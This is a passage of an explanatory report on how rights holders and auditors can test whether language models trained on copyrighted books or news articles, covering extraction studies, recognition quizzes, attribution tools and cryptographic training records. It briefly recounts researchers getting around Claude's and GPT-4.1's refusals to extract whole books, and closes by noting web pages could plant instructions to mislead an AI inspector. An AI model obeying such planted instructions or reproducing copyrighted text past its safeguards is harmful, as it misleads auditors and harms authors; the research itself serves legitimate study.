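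Cooper and colleagues measured how much the length of the completion matters by testing the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training. When the model had to supply 10 tokens, it completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the others, so about a quarter of its apparent successes on the training passages could have been good guesses. When it had to supply 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and one of the 5,000 others, which turned out to have been in the training data.

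The 50-token test makes very few false accusations, but here it missed more than 99% of the passages used in training.

Even a long match doesn't show that the model was trained on the text if the prompt contained it or the chatbot looked it up on the web. Finding a prompt that makes a model produce a particular sentence doesn't reliably show this either. Cooper and colleagues found prompts that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but they could also make it produce a statement that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training.

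Like the other tests on a model's text, a valid match identifies the wording but not which site's copy the developer used.

### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applied the 50-token test to 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file sharing. The researchers drew 100 at random and chose the other 100 to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

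The researchers tested overlapping passages, each starting 10 characters after the previous one, which gave about 27,000 passages for a short novel such as *The Great Gatsby*. They used each model's token probabilities to calculate the chance of an exact continuation without generating any text, and counted a passage as extracted if that chance was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its text that lies in at least one extracted passage.

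The table shows coverage at two stricter thresholds for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models had trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, chance of 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
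| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter* so thoroughly that researchers could generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole book from its first few words. It had also memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. But most books had less than 2% coverage, and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* stayed below 0.4% in every model. An extraction test would have given Kadrey almost no evidence that his book had been used, even though it had.

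Extraction rates differ between individual books, so an average can mislead. Only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, which, on its own, would suggest that memorisation is a rare accident.

The researchers checked for false positives with four books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. In one of them, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, none of about 62,000 passages reached even a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books, could still complete passages from the King James Bible and a Barack Obama speech that Ta-Nehisi Coates quotes in *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Authors should therefore rely on passages that appear only in their own books.

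Cooper and colleagues later used such newer books to set a lower threshold. They paired *The Hunger Games*, for instance, with a later novel in the same series. After removing the later novel's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe, they took the highest remaining probability as the limit of what Llama 3.1 70B could predict without training on a text. By this standard, the model had memorised 53% of *The Hunger Games* and 69% of *The Da Vinci Code*. They tested the thriller *Killer Instinct* with a fourth pair and found practically no memorisation, although that book was also in the training data.

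Most of this memorised text would never appear in an answer. Someone who tried each passage 100,000 times could expect to recover only about 12% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Outsiders can't get the rest of the evidence from a closed model because they can't see its probabilities.

### Books in commercial models

Commercial developers train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text and may also filter the answers. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether whole books could still be extracted. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright, from four commercial models. They chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well, so their success rate doesn't apply to books in general.

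They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
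| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, but even a small share can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced came to about 3,700 words.

The figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each and had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 but not those of Gemini and Grok. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more by restarting at each later chapter, so the 4.0% partly measures how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

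As a check, Ahmed and colleagues tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models were trained, and recovered nothing. One book is too few to measure an error rate, so the main evidence that the models were trained on a book is the length of the matches. The researchers also recovered nothing from *The Duchess War*, a romance novel that has been in Books3 since 2020. The result was therefore the same for a novel the models couldn't have seen and one their developers may well have used.

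Retelling a book's scene in different words doesn't count as extraction. GPT-4.1 did this with *A Game of Thrones*, keeping the characters and events, and scored zero.

Extracted text can itself also matter legally, because a German court held in GEMA v OpenAI that text memorised in a model and its reproduction in answers can both be infringing copies.

### A disputed figure of 90%

In March 2026, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Even when fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, which suggests that the models had learned this text in earlier training.

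Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the total counts matches as short as five words. The models received a detailed plot summary of each book excerpt and wrote 100 versions of the scene. Every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book counted towards the total, unless the summary already contained it.

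Suppose our newspaper tested its article this way, and the article says the fire "broke out shortly after midnight". A model given a prompt about a fire just after midnight could easily write those five words in one of 100 attempts, even if it was never trained on the article. Across a whole archive, such coincidences could add up to a large share of the text.

Cooper points to signs that this happened. For 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, the reported total was between 20% and 51%, although no single answer matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on invented stories instead of real novels, its score for *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest match stayed at 18 words. Liu and Mireshghallah didn't test books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how high the score gets by coincidence.

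Cooper co-wrote the two studies of books described above and so has a stake in how researchers measure memorisation, but anyone can check these points against the published results. The points undermine the claim about how much of each book the models memorised, but they don't affect the longest matches, which ran to more than 460 words and which Cooper accepts as genuine. A rights holder who only has to prove that a developer used a book would do better to present one such passage than a percentage. Cooper wrote the critique because people involved in current or planned lawsuits had asked about citing the higher figure.

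### Recognising the real paragraph

A model that doesn't reproduce a text may still be able to identify it. *DE-COP* (Duarte et al., 2024) tests for this with a multiple-choice quiz. Another model writes three paraphrases of a passage, and the model being tested has to pick the original from the four options. Since models tend to choose certain positions more often, such as option A, the test repeats each question with the options in all 24 possible orders. Thirty passages from one book therefore give 720 answers.

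Random guessing would get 25% of the quiz questions right, but a model can beat that without having seen the book, because human writing and machine paraphrases differ in style. The tester therefore compares the model's score on the suspect book with its scores on books published after the model was trained. The quiz requires only the model's answers, so it works on commercial chatbots.

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) gave OpenAI's models this quiz on books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books founded by co-author Tim O'Reilly. The company had no licensing agreement with OpenAI at the time. Its website shows parts of each book for free and keeps the rest behind a paywall, so signs of training on the paywalled parts would suggest that OpenAI had got them without the publisher's permission. All the tested books were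 in LibGen, a pirate library.

The researchers collected 13,962 paragraphs from 34 books. For each model, they averaged the quiz scores within each book and measured how well these averages separated books published before the model's training cutoff from books published after it. On the paywalled text, the AUC was 0.82 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for the smaller GPT-4o Mini and 0.54 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

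Splitting the books by date introduces the flaw that spoiled earlier benchmarks, because changes in language could make the older books easier. Rosenblat and colleagues tried to control for this by testing GPT-4o Mini, which has the same October 2023 cutoff as GPT-4o. Such changes should have helped both models, but the smaller one did hardly better than chance. The researchers add that the quiz compares each paragraph only with its own paraphrases, which contain the same names, dates and ideas.

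Both arguments reduce the problem without removing it. GPT-4o may have more information about established programming tools than about new ones, which could help it detect small technical errors in paraphrases. A weaker model might miss such errors in all the books. GPT-4o Mini's low score would then reflect its limited ability rather than the absence of a date effect. The researchers acknowledge that differences in the models' size or design could obscure the comparison.

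The sample is also small. The AUC of 0.82 comes from 24 books, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Fewer than a fifth of the paragraphs came from the newer books. Two of those books contain text that the model might have seen, which would tend to hide a difference between the newer and older books.

The paywall comparison is weaker still. GPT-4o's AUC was 0.64 for the free previews, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.93. The gap between paywalled and free text was statistically significant in one analysis, but not when the researchers compared matched parts of the same books. The study is a good reason to ask OpenAI about O'Reilly's books, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on any particular one, and Rosenblat and colleagues say that tests of this kind are not enough by themselves.

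### Searching the training data for matches

Attribution works in the opposite direction from extraction tests and quizzes, from the model's answer back to its sources. In April 2025 AI2 released a tool that does this for its own OLMo models by searching everything they trained on. For the largest, that is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

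1. The tool finds every stretch of the answer that also appears word for word in the training data, and keeps the longest version of each. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To find them, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data, so long stretches with rare words get the lowest scores. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in their test, keeps 23.
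3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and combines matches from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how much vocabulary they share with the user's question and the whole answer.

For the first step, the tool uses an index that AI2 prepared in advance, because reading through all the data for each answer would take far too long. The index lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, the tool goes to where the phrase would belong in this order, as a reader does with a dictionary. If the exact phrase isn't there, the entries on either side show how much of its beginning appears anywhere in the data. The whole search takes about 4.5 seconds per answer on one computer with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage.

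Exact-match tracing is therefore fast enough, but the limited relevance of the documents it finds is an obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o gave the top-ranked document an average relevance score of 1.82 and the first five an average of 1.50. A human expert who graded an earlier version gave similar scores.

The tool also misses sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share. The study gave a score of 1 if the true source came first in the results, ½ if it came second, and so on. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's average score was 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method's, although it did better on snippets of seven tokens. A chatbot's paraphrase of our newspaper's report would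 be hard to trace for the same reason.

### One sentence in 5,000 documents

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the model's answer. In one of their examples, an OLMo model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool finds those words in the model's training data.

Suppose 5,000 training documents contain that sentence, and one is an article from our newspaper. OLMoTrace would show ten of the 5,000, so the article would appear 0.2% of the time. If the developer removed the article and retrained the model, the answer would almost certainly stay the same, because 4,999 other documents would still contain the sentence. If the developer removed all 5,000, the model might no longer be able to state the fact.

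An article can also affect an answer without sharing any wording with it. A model might learn from our harbour-fire report that the cannery had closed, then state this in different words. An exact-match search would miss the report and might highlight an unrelated page that shares a phrase with the answer.

The difference matters if money depends on the result. Imagine that an answer earns $100 for its sources and that any one of the 5,000 copies would have been enough to produce it. The newspaper's payment would depend on the rule:

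| Rule | Payment to the newspaper |
|---|---|
| Divide the money among the ten documents shown | $10 if its article is among them, otherwise nothing |
| Pay for the effect of removing only its article | Nothing |
| Pay the article's Shapley value | 2 cents |

The Shapley value, from game theory, credits each document with the average improvement it brings when the documents are added one at a time, in every possible order. Here only the first document in each order makes a difference, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being first, so each gets 1/5,000 of the credit. This avoids giving 5,000 useful documents no credit at all, but it also credits 4,999 sites that may have copied the sentence from the newspaper.

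### Estimating an article's influence

The direct way to measure an article's effect is to retrain the model without it and see how the answer changes. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) traces their use in machine learning to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang. The central formula is:

rise in loss on the answer ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*<sub>answer</sub> · *H*<sup>−1</sup>*g*<sub>article</sub>

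The loss is higher when the model finds the answer less likely, so a positive result means that the article had made the answer more likely. The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out how the loss on the article would change if each of the model's weights rose slightly. The resulting list of numbers, one per weight, is the article's gradient, *g*<sub>article</sub>.
2. Adjust this list for how strongly the rest of the training data holds each weight in place. The table *H*, called the Hessian, contains this information, and *H*<sup>−1</sup> is its inverse. Dividing by *n*, the number of training documents, gives the estimated change in the weights if the article were missing.
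3. Work out the same kind of gradient for the answer, *g*<sub>answer</sub>.
4. Multiply the two lists weight by weight and add up the products.

Suppose a model has a single weight and 1,000 training documents, the article's gradient is 2, the answer's gradient is 3, and *H* is 4. Without the article, the weight would be 2 / (4 × 1,000) = 0.0005 higher. The loss on the answer would rise by 3 × 0.0005 = 0.0015, which would make the answer about 0.15% less likely.

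The formula is much harder to apply to real models. For the largest OLMo 2, which has 32 billion weights, *H* would have about 10<sup>21</sup> entries. At two bytes per number, one document's gradient takes up 64 gigabytes, so the gradients of all 3.2 billion training documents would fill about 200 billion gigabytes. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers usually stop training large language models before that point.

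Newer methods simplify different parts of the calculation. Some approximate *H*, and others compress each gradient. If 4,000 numbers per document were enough, the whole collection would fit into 26 terabytes, but computing those numbers would still require processing all the training data again. A third group avoids *H* by adding up the products of the two gradients at several points during training. Libraries such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) make these attribution methods easier to run on large language models for someone who has the model and its data.

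Most methods also need to compute a new gradient for each answer. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) describes even this as prohibitive for large generative models with many users. It proposes doing the heavy computation in advance, then comparing the answer's loss in two slightly altered versions of the model, one that gives a training example more weight and one that gives it less. Each comparison then takes about as much computation as an ordinary prediction. But a scheme that kept one such pair for each of 1,000 publishers would still need 2,000 predictions for every answer.

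A tracing method's accuracy is harder to establish than its cost. The most direct check is to retrain a model many times on random parts of its data and see whether the method predicted how the answers would change. This is feasible for small models but too expensive for a model trained on trillions of tokens. Another check is whether, when the model states a fact, the method ranks documents containing that fact above others. This is cheaper, but it only tests whether the method finds relevant documents, and the model may have learned the fact from other documents.

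Such checks have given discouraging results for large models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions unstable, and inaccurate on larger networks. Liu, Blanton and colleagues chose exact matching for OLMoTrace partly because they considered influence functions unworkable for trillions of tokens. Different methods can also give conflicting attributions for the same answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

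### Paying publishers by attribution

Some researchers hope that attribution will also help set a price for training data. In principle, a developer could put part of its revenue into a pool and divide it according to how much each publisher's work contributed to the model's answers. From a pool of $1 million a month, a newspaper with a 0.3% share would get $3,000 a month.

Such a scheme would have to settle several questions that better software can't answer. The parties would have to agree on what counts as a contribution, since shared wording and causal influence can give very different shares. They would have to fix the method in advance, so that neither side could pick the result it preferred. If several sites carried the same agency report, somebody would have to establish who owned it. And if the scheme paid for matching text, it would need to detect copies, since a site could earn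 money by copying popular sentences.

Exact matching is the only one of these methods that the public can already use on a full training dataset. OLMoTrace, available on AI2's website, shows users possible sources for an answer, but its makers say the documents it finds shouldn't be treated as citations. It also doesn't calculate payments. Parties to a licensing deal, such as Meta and News Corp, can avoid that problem by agreeing on a sum.

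Paying for articles by use is much easier when a chatbot retrieves them live than when a model is trained on them. When a chatbot fetches articles to answer questions, its operator can record which ones it fetched and how often. The operator still can't be sure how much an article shaped an answer, but it knows that the model received it. No such record links an answer to particular articles in the training data.

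An outsider can't fill this gap with a search engine, because the web isn't the same as the training data. Our newspaper could find its sentence on 5,000 websites without learning which of them the developer used. An influence estimate requires the model's weights as well as the training documents. OpenAI or Google could build an index like AI2's for its own models, since the main part of the software is free to use.

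A commercial developer has good reasons not to run a tracing tool voluntarily. The tool's index would let its staff find every unlicensed article in the training data within seconds, and a court might order the company to hand over the results. Even if the developer sent a newspaper a monthly statement showing a 0.02% share, the newspaper would have to trust that the index was complete and that the developer had counted every answer.

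## Training records that an outsider can check

A developer that denies using a newspaper's articles is asking outsiders to trust it, as is one that reports a 0.02% share. Tests on the finished model can't confirm the denial, because a model can train on an article without keeping a detectable trace of it. Records made during training could confirm it if outsiders can check that they are genuine and complete. Researchers have produced checkable records for language models with up to 2 billion parameters, adding less than a fifth to the training time. For large commercial models, the most practical check at present is probably to have an independent inspector search the training data confidentially.

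One statistical test is designed to show that a model was not trained on a dataset. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compares the token probabilities of two models. The models tend to rank a dataset's tokens in a more similar order if neither has trained on it than if one has. The test correctly ruled out training for every dataset tried. But it works on whole datasets rather than single articles, and it requires token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold.

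### What dataset records leave out

Many datasets lack even a reliable statement of their licence. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections in *The Data Provenance Initiative*. They looked for the licence each dataset's creators had chosen, then compared it with the licence shown on three websites that list datasets.

| Website | No licence stated | Entry more permissive than the creators' licence |
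|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

The two columns overlap because the audit counted a blank entry as too permissive if the creators had restricted the data. Creators had limited 432 of the datasets to non-commercial or academic use, but Hugging Face listed 122 of these as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217. One common cause of these errors was that contributors mistook a project's code licence for its data licence.

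The auditors reduced the share of datasets with no known licence to 30% by searching papers and project pages. Even a correct licence entry shows only what the dataset's creators allow, and they may not own the text they collected.

Licences also get lost after a developer has trained a model. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. Of the datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences, 96.5% lacked the full licence text, which those licences require users to pass on. Of the models trained on datasets that did include the full text and a copyright notice, only 28% kept the notice.

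*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a later audit is far easier if the dataset preserves the source of each item and the terms that came with it. For our newspaper article, a usable record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The page's address on the newspaper's site, and the Common Crawl file that contained it |
| Date of copy | 14 March 2022 |
| Opt-out status on that date | None in robots.txt; saved copies of that file and the site's terms |
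| Licence | None |
| Later changes | Extracted the text, removed the menus, merged two duplicates |
| Use | Training run 7, but not run 8 |

The opt-out of August 2023 should go into a new, dated entry, so that anyone can see which rules applied when the crawler made the copy. The record should also keep the addresses of merged duplicates. Otherwise, a developer could merge the newspaper's copy with one from a partner site, keep only the partner's address and lose the evidence that it had copied the newspaper's page.

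### Fixing a dataset with hashes

A developer could still rewrite these records once a dispute began. It can rule this out by first publishing a hash commitment, a short code that commits it to the dataset's contents without revealing them. A hash function always gives the same code for the same text, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

Suppose a dataset has four documents. Real codes usually have 64 characters, but two are enough for an example:

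| Document | Code |
|---|---|
| Recipe | 1c |
| Harbour-fire article | 4f |
| Football report | 9a |
| Patent | d2 |

The developer makes the commitment in three steps:

1. It sorts the codes and hashes them in pairs. Here 1c and 4f give 73, while 9a and d2 give e8.
2. It hashes the results together, so 73 and e8 give 5b.
3. It publishes 5b, with the date, before it trains the model.

If the developer later removes the harbour-fire article from the list, the final code will no longer be 5b.

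To prove that the article is in the dataset, the developer gives the newspaper the codes 1c and e8. The newspaper hashes its own article to get 4f, combines that with 1c to get 73, then combines 73 with e8 to get 5b, which matches the published code. The newspaper learns nothing about the text of the other documents. This stays practical for huge datasets, since the developer would need to provide only 32 codes for a collection of 3.2 billion documents.

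Sorting the codes also lets the developer prove that an article is not on the list. Suppose the newspaper asks about another article, whose code is 6e. In the sorted list, 6e would come between 4f and 9a. The developer reveals those two codes, along with 1c and d2, and the newspaper can calculate that 4f and 9a are in second and third place, which leaves no room for 6e between them. In a large dataset, an inspector would have to confirm that the whole list is in order, but could do this from the codes without reading any documents.

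This proves only that the exact text is absent. A dataset builder usually removes menus and changes the spacing, so the stored article would have a different code from the newspaper's file. The parties could agree on a standard way to clean the text, or the developer could commit to every run of, say, 50 words. But a commitment can't show that the developer trained the model only on this dataset.

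### Connecting the dataset to the model

Researchers have tested several ways to make that connection on language models:

| Method | What a successful check shows | What it relies on | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data (2023) | Training broadly followed the declared data | An auditor who may see the data, code and weights | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of the training computation, plus some retraining |
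| Signed training log (2026) | The logged updates probably used the recorded data | A program that the developer can't tamper with | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning (2025) | Each proved step used the committed data | Standard cryptography, and a base model taken as given | 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes per step, plus time for commitments |

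Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced proof-of-training-data. It works as follows:

1. The developer hashes every document and uses the result to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order, so it is very hard to invent a false dataset that fits the finished model.
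2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints.
3. An auditor samples 1% of the data and checks whether the model became better at predicting each piece just after it supposedly trained on it. Models remember recent data best.
4. The auditor looks for suspiciously large changes between checkpoints, then repeats the training for those stretches and compares the results.

The method is better at catching a developer that skipped declared data than one that added undeclared data, because the auditor can't test the model's memory of documents that nobody has declared. In experiments on a model with 124 million parameters, Choi and colleagues could detect additions by repeating part of the training. The smallest addition they tried was 5% of the data used between two checkpoints, or about 25 million tokens. That equals 25,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each, so our newspaper's 1,000 articles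 would be much harder to notice. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method "cannot yet detect copyright violations".

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update to a model's weights. A program on the developer's computers stores a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, along with hashes of the data used. Each entry depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the rest of the log. The program also repeats a random 1% of updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. Liu and Sharma designed the log so that someone who has the model but not its training data can check that a particular text was left out.

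The chance of catching at least one false update rises with the number of false updates. If the program repeats 1% of updates, a single false one has a 99% chance of going undetected. The program would catch at least one of 100 false updates 63% of the time, and at least one of 500 more than 99% of the time. In the experiments, the false data was spread evenly across the run. A developer might instead pack 1,000 articles into two or three large updates, which these checks would usually miss. Repeating more updates would make this more likely to be caught but would slow training.

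The log also depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or alter the program without breaking the log. That may be reasonable for a researcher entering a public leaderboard, one use they propose, but it is a bolder assumption about a large company facing a lawsuit.

### Secure hardware

A chip can make such a log more trustworthy. A trusted execution environment is a protected area where a program runs without the computer's operator being able to read or alter it. In a process called attestation, the chip measures the software when the program starts and signs the measurement with a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends this protection to GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and encrypts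 the connections between them.

An attested training program could hash each batch of data, train on it, and then sign the list of hashes together with a hash of the finished weights. Attestation would prove which program ran, and the signed list would show which data it processed. The outsider must trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken into the chip.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe secure hardware as fast compared with cryptographic proofs. However, the most widely available protected environments are in ordinary processors, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes running a whole training job inside such an environment as often impractical. It instead uses a small protected program to spot-check the work of a fast, unprotected chip. The paper is about privacy, so it doesn't establish how large a model could be trained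 with an attested log of its data, or at what cost.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers it used. The developer commits to its data and weights, then rewrites the training calculation as equations in whole numbers. A verifier tests these equations at random points that the developer couldn't predict. The test is much quicker than repeating the calculation, and a false result has almost no chance of passing.

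ZkAudit, a system described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), offers roughly what a publisher would want. The developer proves that its committed model came from its committed dataset. An auditor can then ask about the dataset, such as whether it contains a certain article, and receive an answer with a proof. But *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ZkAudit took 328 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with only 3.5 million parameters.

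*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles much larger models by proving only LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute. A verifier can check each proof in under four seconds, but generating it takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step. On one GPU, proving 10,000 steps with one example each would take two to four weeks, not counting the time for commitments. If the same ratio applied to a three-month pretraining run, the proof would take about 250 years on the hardware used for that run.

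The proof also covers only the fine-tuning. If the original model had already trained on our newspaper's articles, Liao and colleagues' method wouldn't show it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, another 2025 system, has the same limit because it starts from an existing public model. But it adds a useful check for licences, since it can prove that every batch came from a committed dataset and followed a declared data policy.

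*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs hide the data and weights but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving how well a committed model predicts a text that the auditor chooses afterwards. Based on separate timings of the main operations, they estimate that each proof takes 131 seconds for 512 tokens and a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof doesn't reveal what the model trained on, but it could support the rank test for planted marks. A newspaper could get verified scores for its published mark and 999 unpublished ones in about 36 hours, without seeing the developer's weights.

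### What a declaration can miss

Even a perfect proof about the declared data doesn't rule out undeclared training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates checking that declared computing follows the rules from checking that there is no undeclared computing. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model's answers to a dataset that an authority has signed. This could help a developer show that it used an archive it had licensed, but it wouldn't show that the developer had used nothing else.

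Suppose a developer trains one model on our newspaper's articles and a second, clean model without them. It could publish a proof for the clean model but give customers the first one. To rule this out, the newspaper would need proof that the chatbot's answers come from the clean model. Such proofs are getting faster. Xia and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 13 minutes to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. The company Attestable now reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model.

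The developer could also start its declared run with weights already trained on the articles. Proof-of-training-data prevents this in a run that starts from scratch, because the dataset determines the starting weights. For a run that starts from an existing model, the newspaper would need that model's training record as well.

A search for an article's hash will also miss reworded copies. If a developer has a language model rewrite the harbour-fire article and trains on the new version, the developer could prove that the original text was absent from the training data, even though it had copied the article to make that version.

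The connection can be even less direct. Company A might train a model on the article, then use the model to write questions and answers about local history. One answer says that the fire destroyed the town's last cannery. Company B trains on this synthetic text without having the article. A search of B's dataset would correctly find no copy of the article, but B's model may have learned from it through A's.

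In Longpre and colleagues' 2023 licence audit, synthetic text made up 45.5% of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use, compared with 12.8% of those open to commercial use. OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, accounted for 12.3% of all the licences in the audit. It is disputed whether those terms bind someone who only downloads text that another person generated.

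A record of synthetic text should name the model that wrote it and link to that model's own training record. If the company that made the model keeps its training data secret, an outsider cannot trace the text any further. Tracing also does not settle whether training on synthetic text derived from an article breaches a consent rule. Copyright protects the article's wording and other creative choices, but not the facts it reports, such as a cannery fire. A licence could go further and forbid the licensee to generate training data from the articles.

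### A confidential search of the data

An inspector can identify altered copies more easily by reading the dataset than by comparing hashes. In a confidential audit, the developer gives an independent inspector access to its training data, and the inspector searches for works that rights holders have submitted. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) mentions a US court ruling that allowed data owners to inspect developers' training data for unauthorised use.

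Such an audit could also happen before anyone complains. Kyrychenko and colleagues point out that under the EU's voluntary code, technical checks of a developer's filtering happen only after someone reports or detects an infringement.

An audit for our newspaper could work like this:

1. The newspaper submits its articles, evidence that it owns them, and the dates of its opt-outs.
2. The inspector recalculates the dataset's final hash and compares it with the one the developer published before training. A difference would mean that the developer had presented different data.
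3. Software searches the dataset for shared passages, then for looser matches.
4. The inspector reads the matches and uses the dataset's records to establish the source, date, opt-out status and licence of each copy.
5. The newspaper receives the results for its own articles, along with a description of what the search could have missed.

Searching a model's training data is feasible. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for overlaps with their test documents. They warn that they may have missed shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps because they only counted matches of at least 40 words.

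Suppose the harbour-fire article has 600 words and the dataset contains four related texts:

| Text in the dataset | Longest shared passage | What the inspector should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's page | 600 words | The developer had the article from the newspaper's site |
| A partner's copy with a new opening | 540 words | The developer had the article from a site that may have had different terms |
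| A rival's report with the same statement from the fire service | 45 words | The match doesn't show that anyone copied the newspaper |
| A rewritten version | 8 words | A 40-word search misses it |

Lowering the limit to eight words would find the rewritten version, but also many texts that only share a common phrase. Software that compares meaning could find it too, along with independent reports of the fire. The inspector would then have to read the matches and look for signs of copying, such as the same unusual details in the same order.

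To measure how much the search misses, the inspector could add 100 altered copies of other articles to a test version of the dataset. If the software finds only 80 of them, "not found" is weaker evidence than if it finds 99. The copies should include cut, merged and paraphrased versions, since a test with exact copies would make almost any search look reliable.

Trade secrets are easier to protect in an inspection than in a public disclosure, because the inspector can work on the developer's isolated computers and leave without a copy of the data. The newspaper needs to know which of its articles were in the data and where they came from. It doesn't need the developer's full list of sources, the proportions in which it mixed them or the settings of its quality filters.

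But someone who asks enough questions can still learn a lot from the answers. A rival developer could submit one page from each of 10,000 websites and learn which sites were in the dataset. The inspector should therefore check who owns the works before searching for them. A public registry of works, like the one the European Commission has been studying for opt-outs, might make this easier if it verified ownership.

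An AI system could also examine sensitive data and release only a conclusion that is safe to share, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests. The paper estimated that this would become feasible within one to four years, and warned that the systems would need to be harder to manipulate. Manipulation is a particular concern for training data because anyone can publish a web page with instructions meant to mislead an AI inspector.

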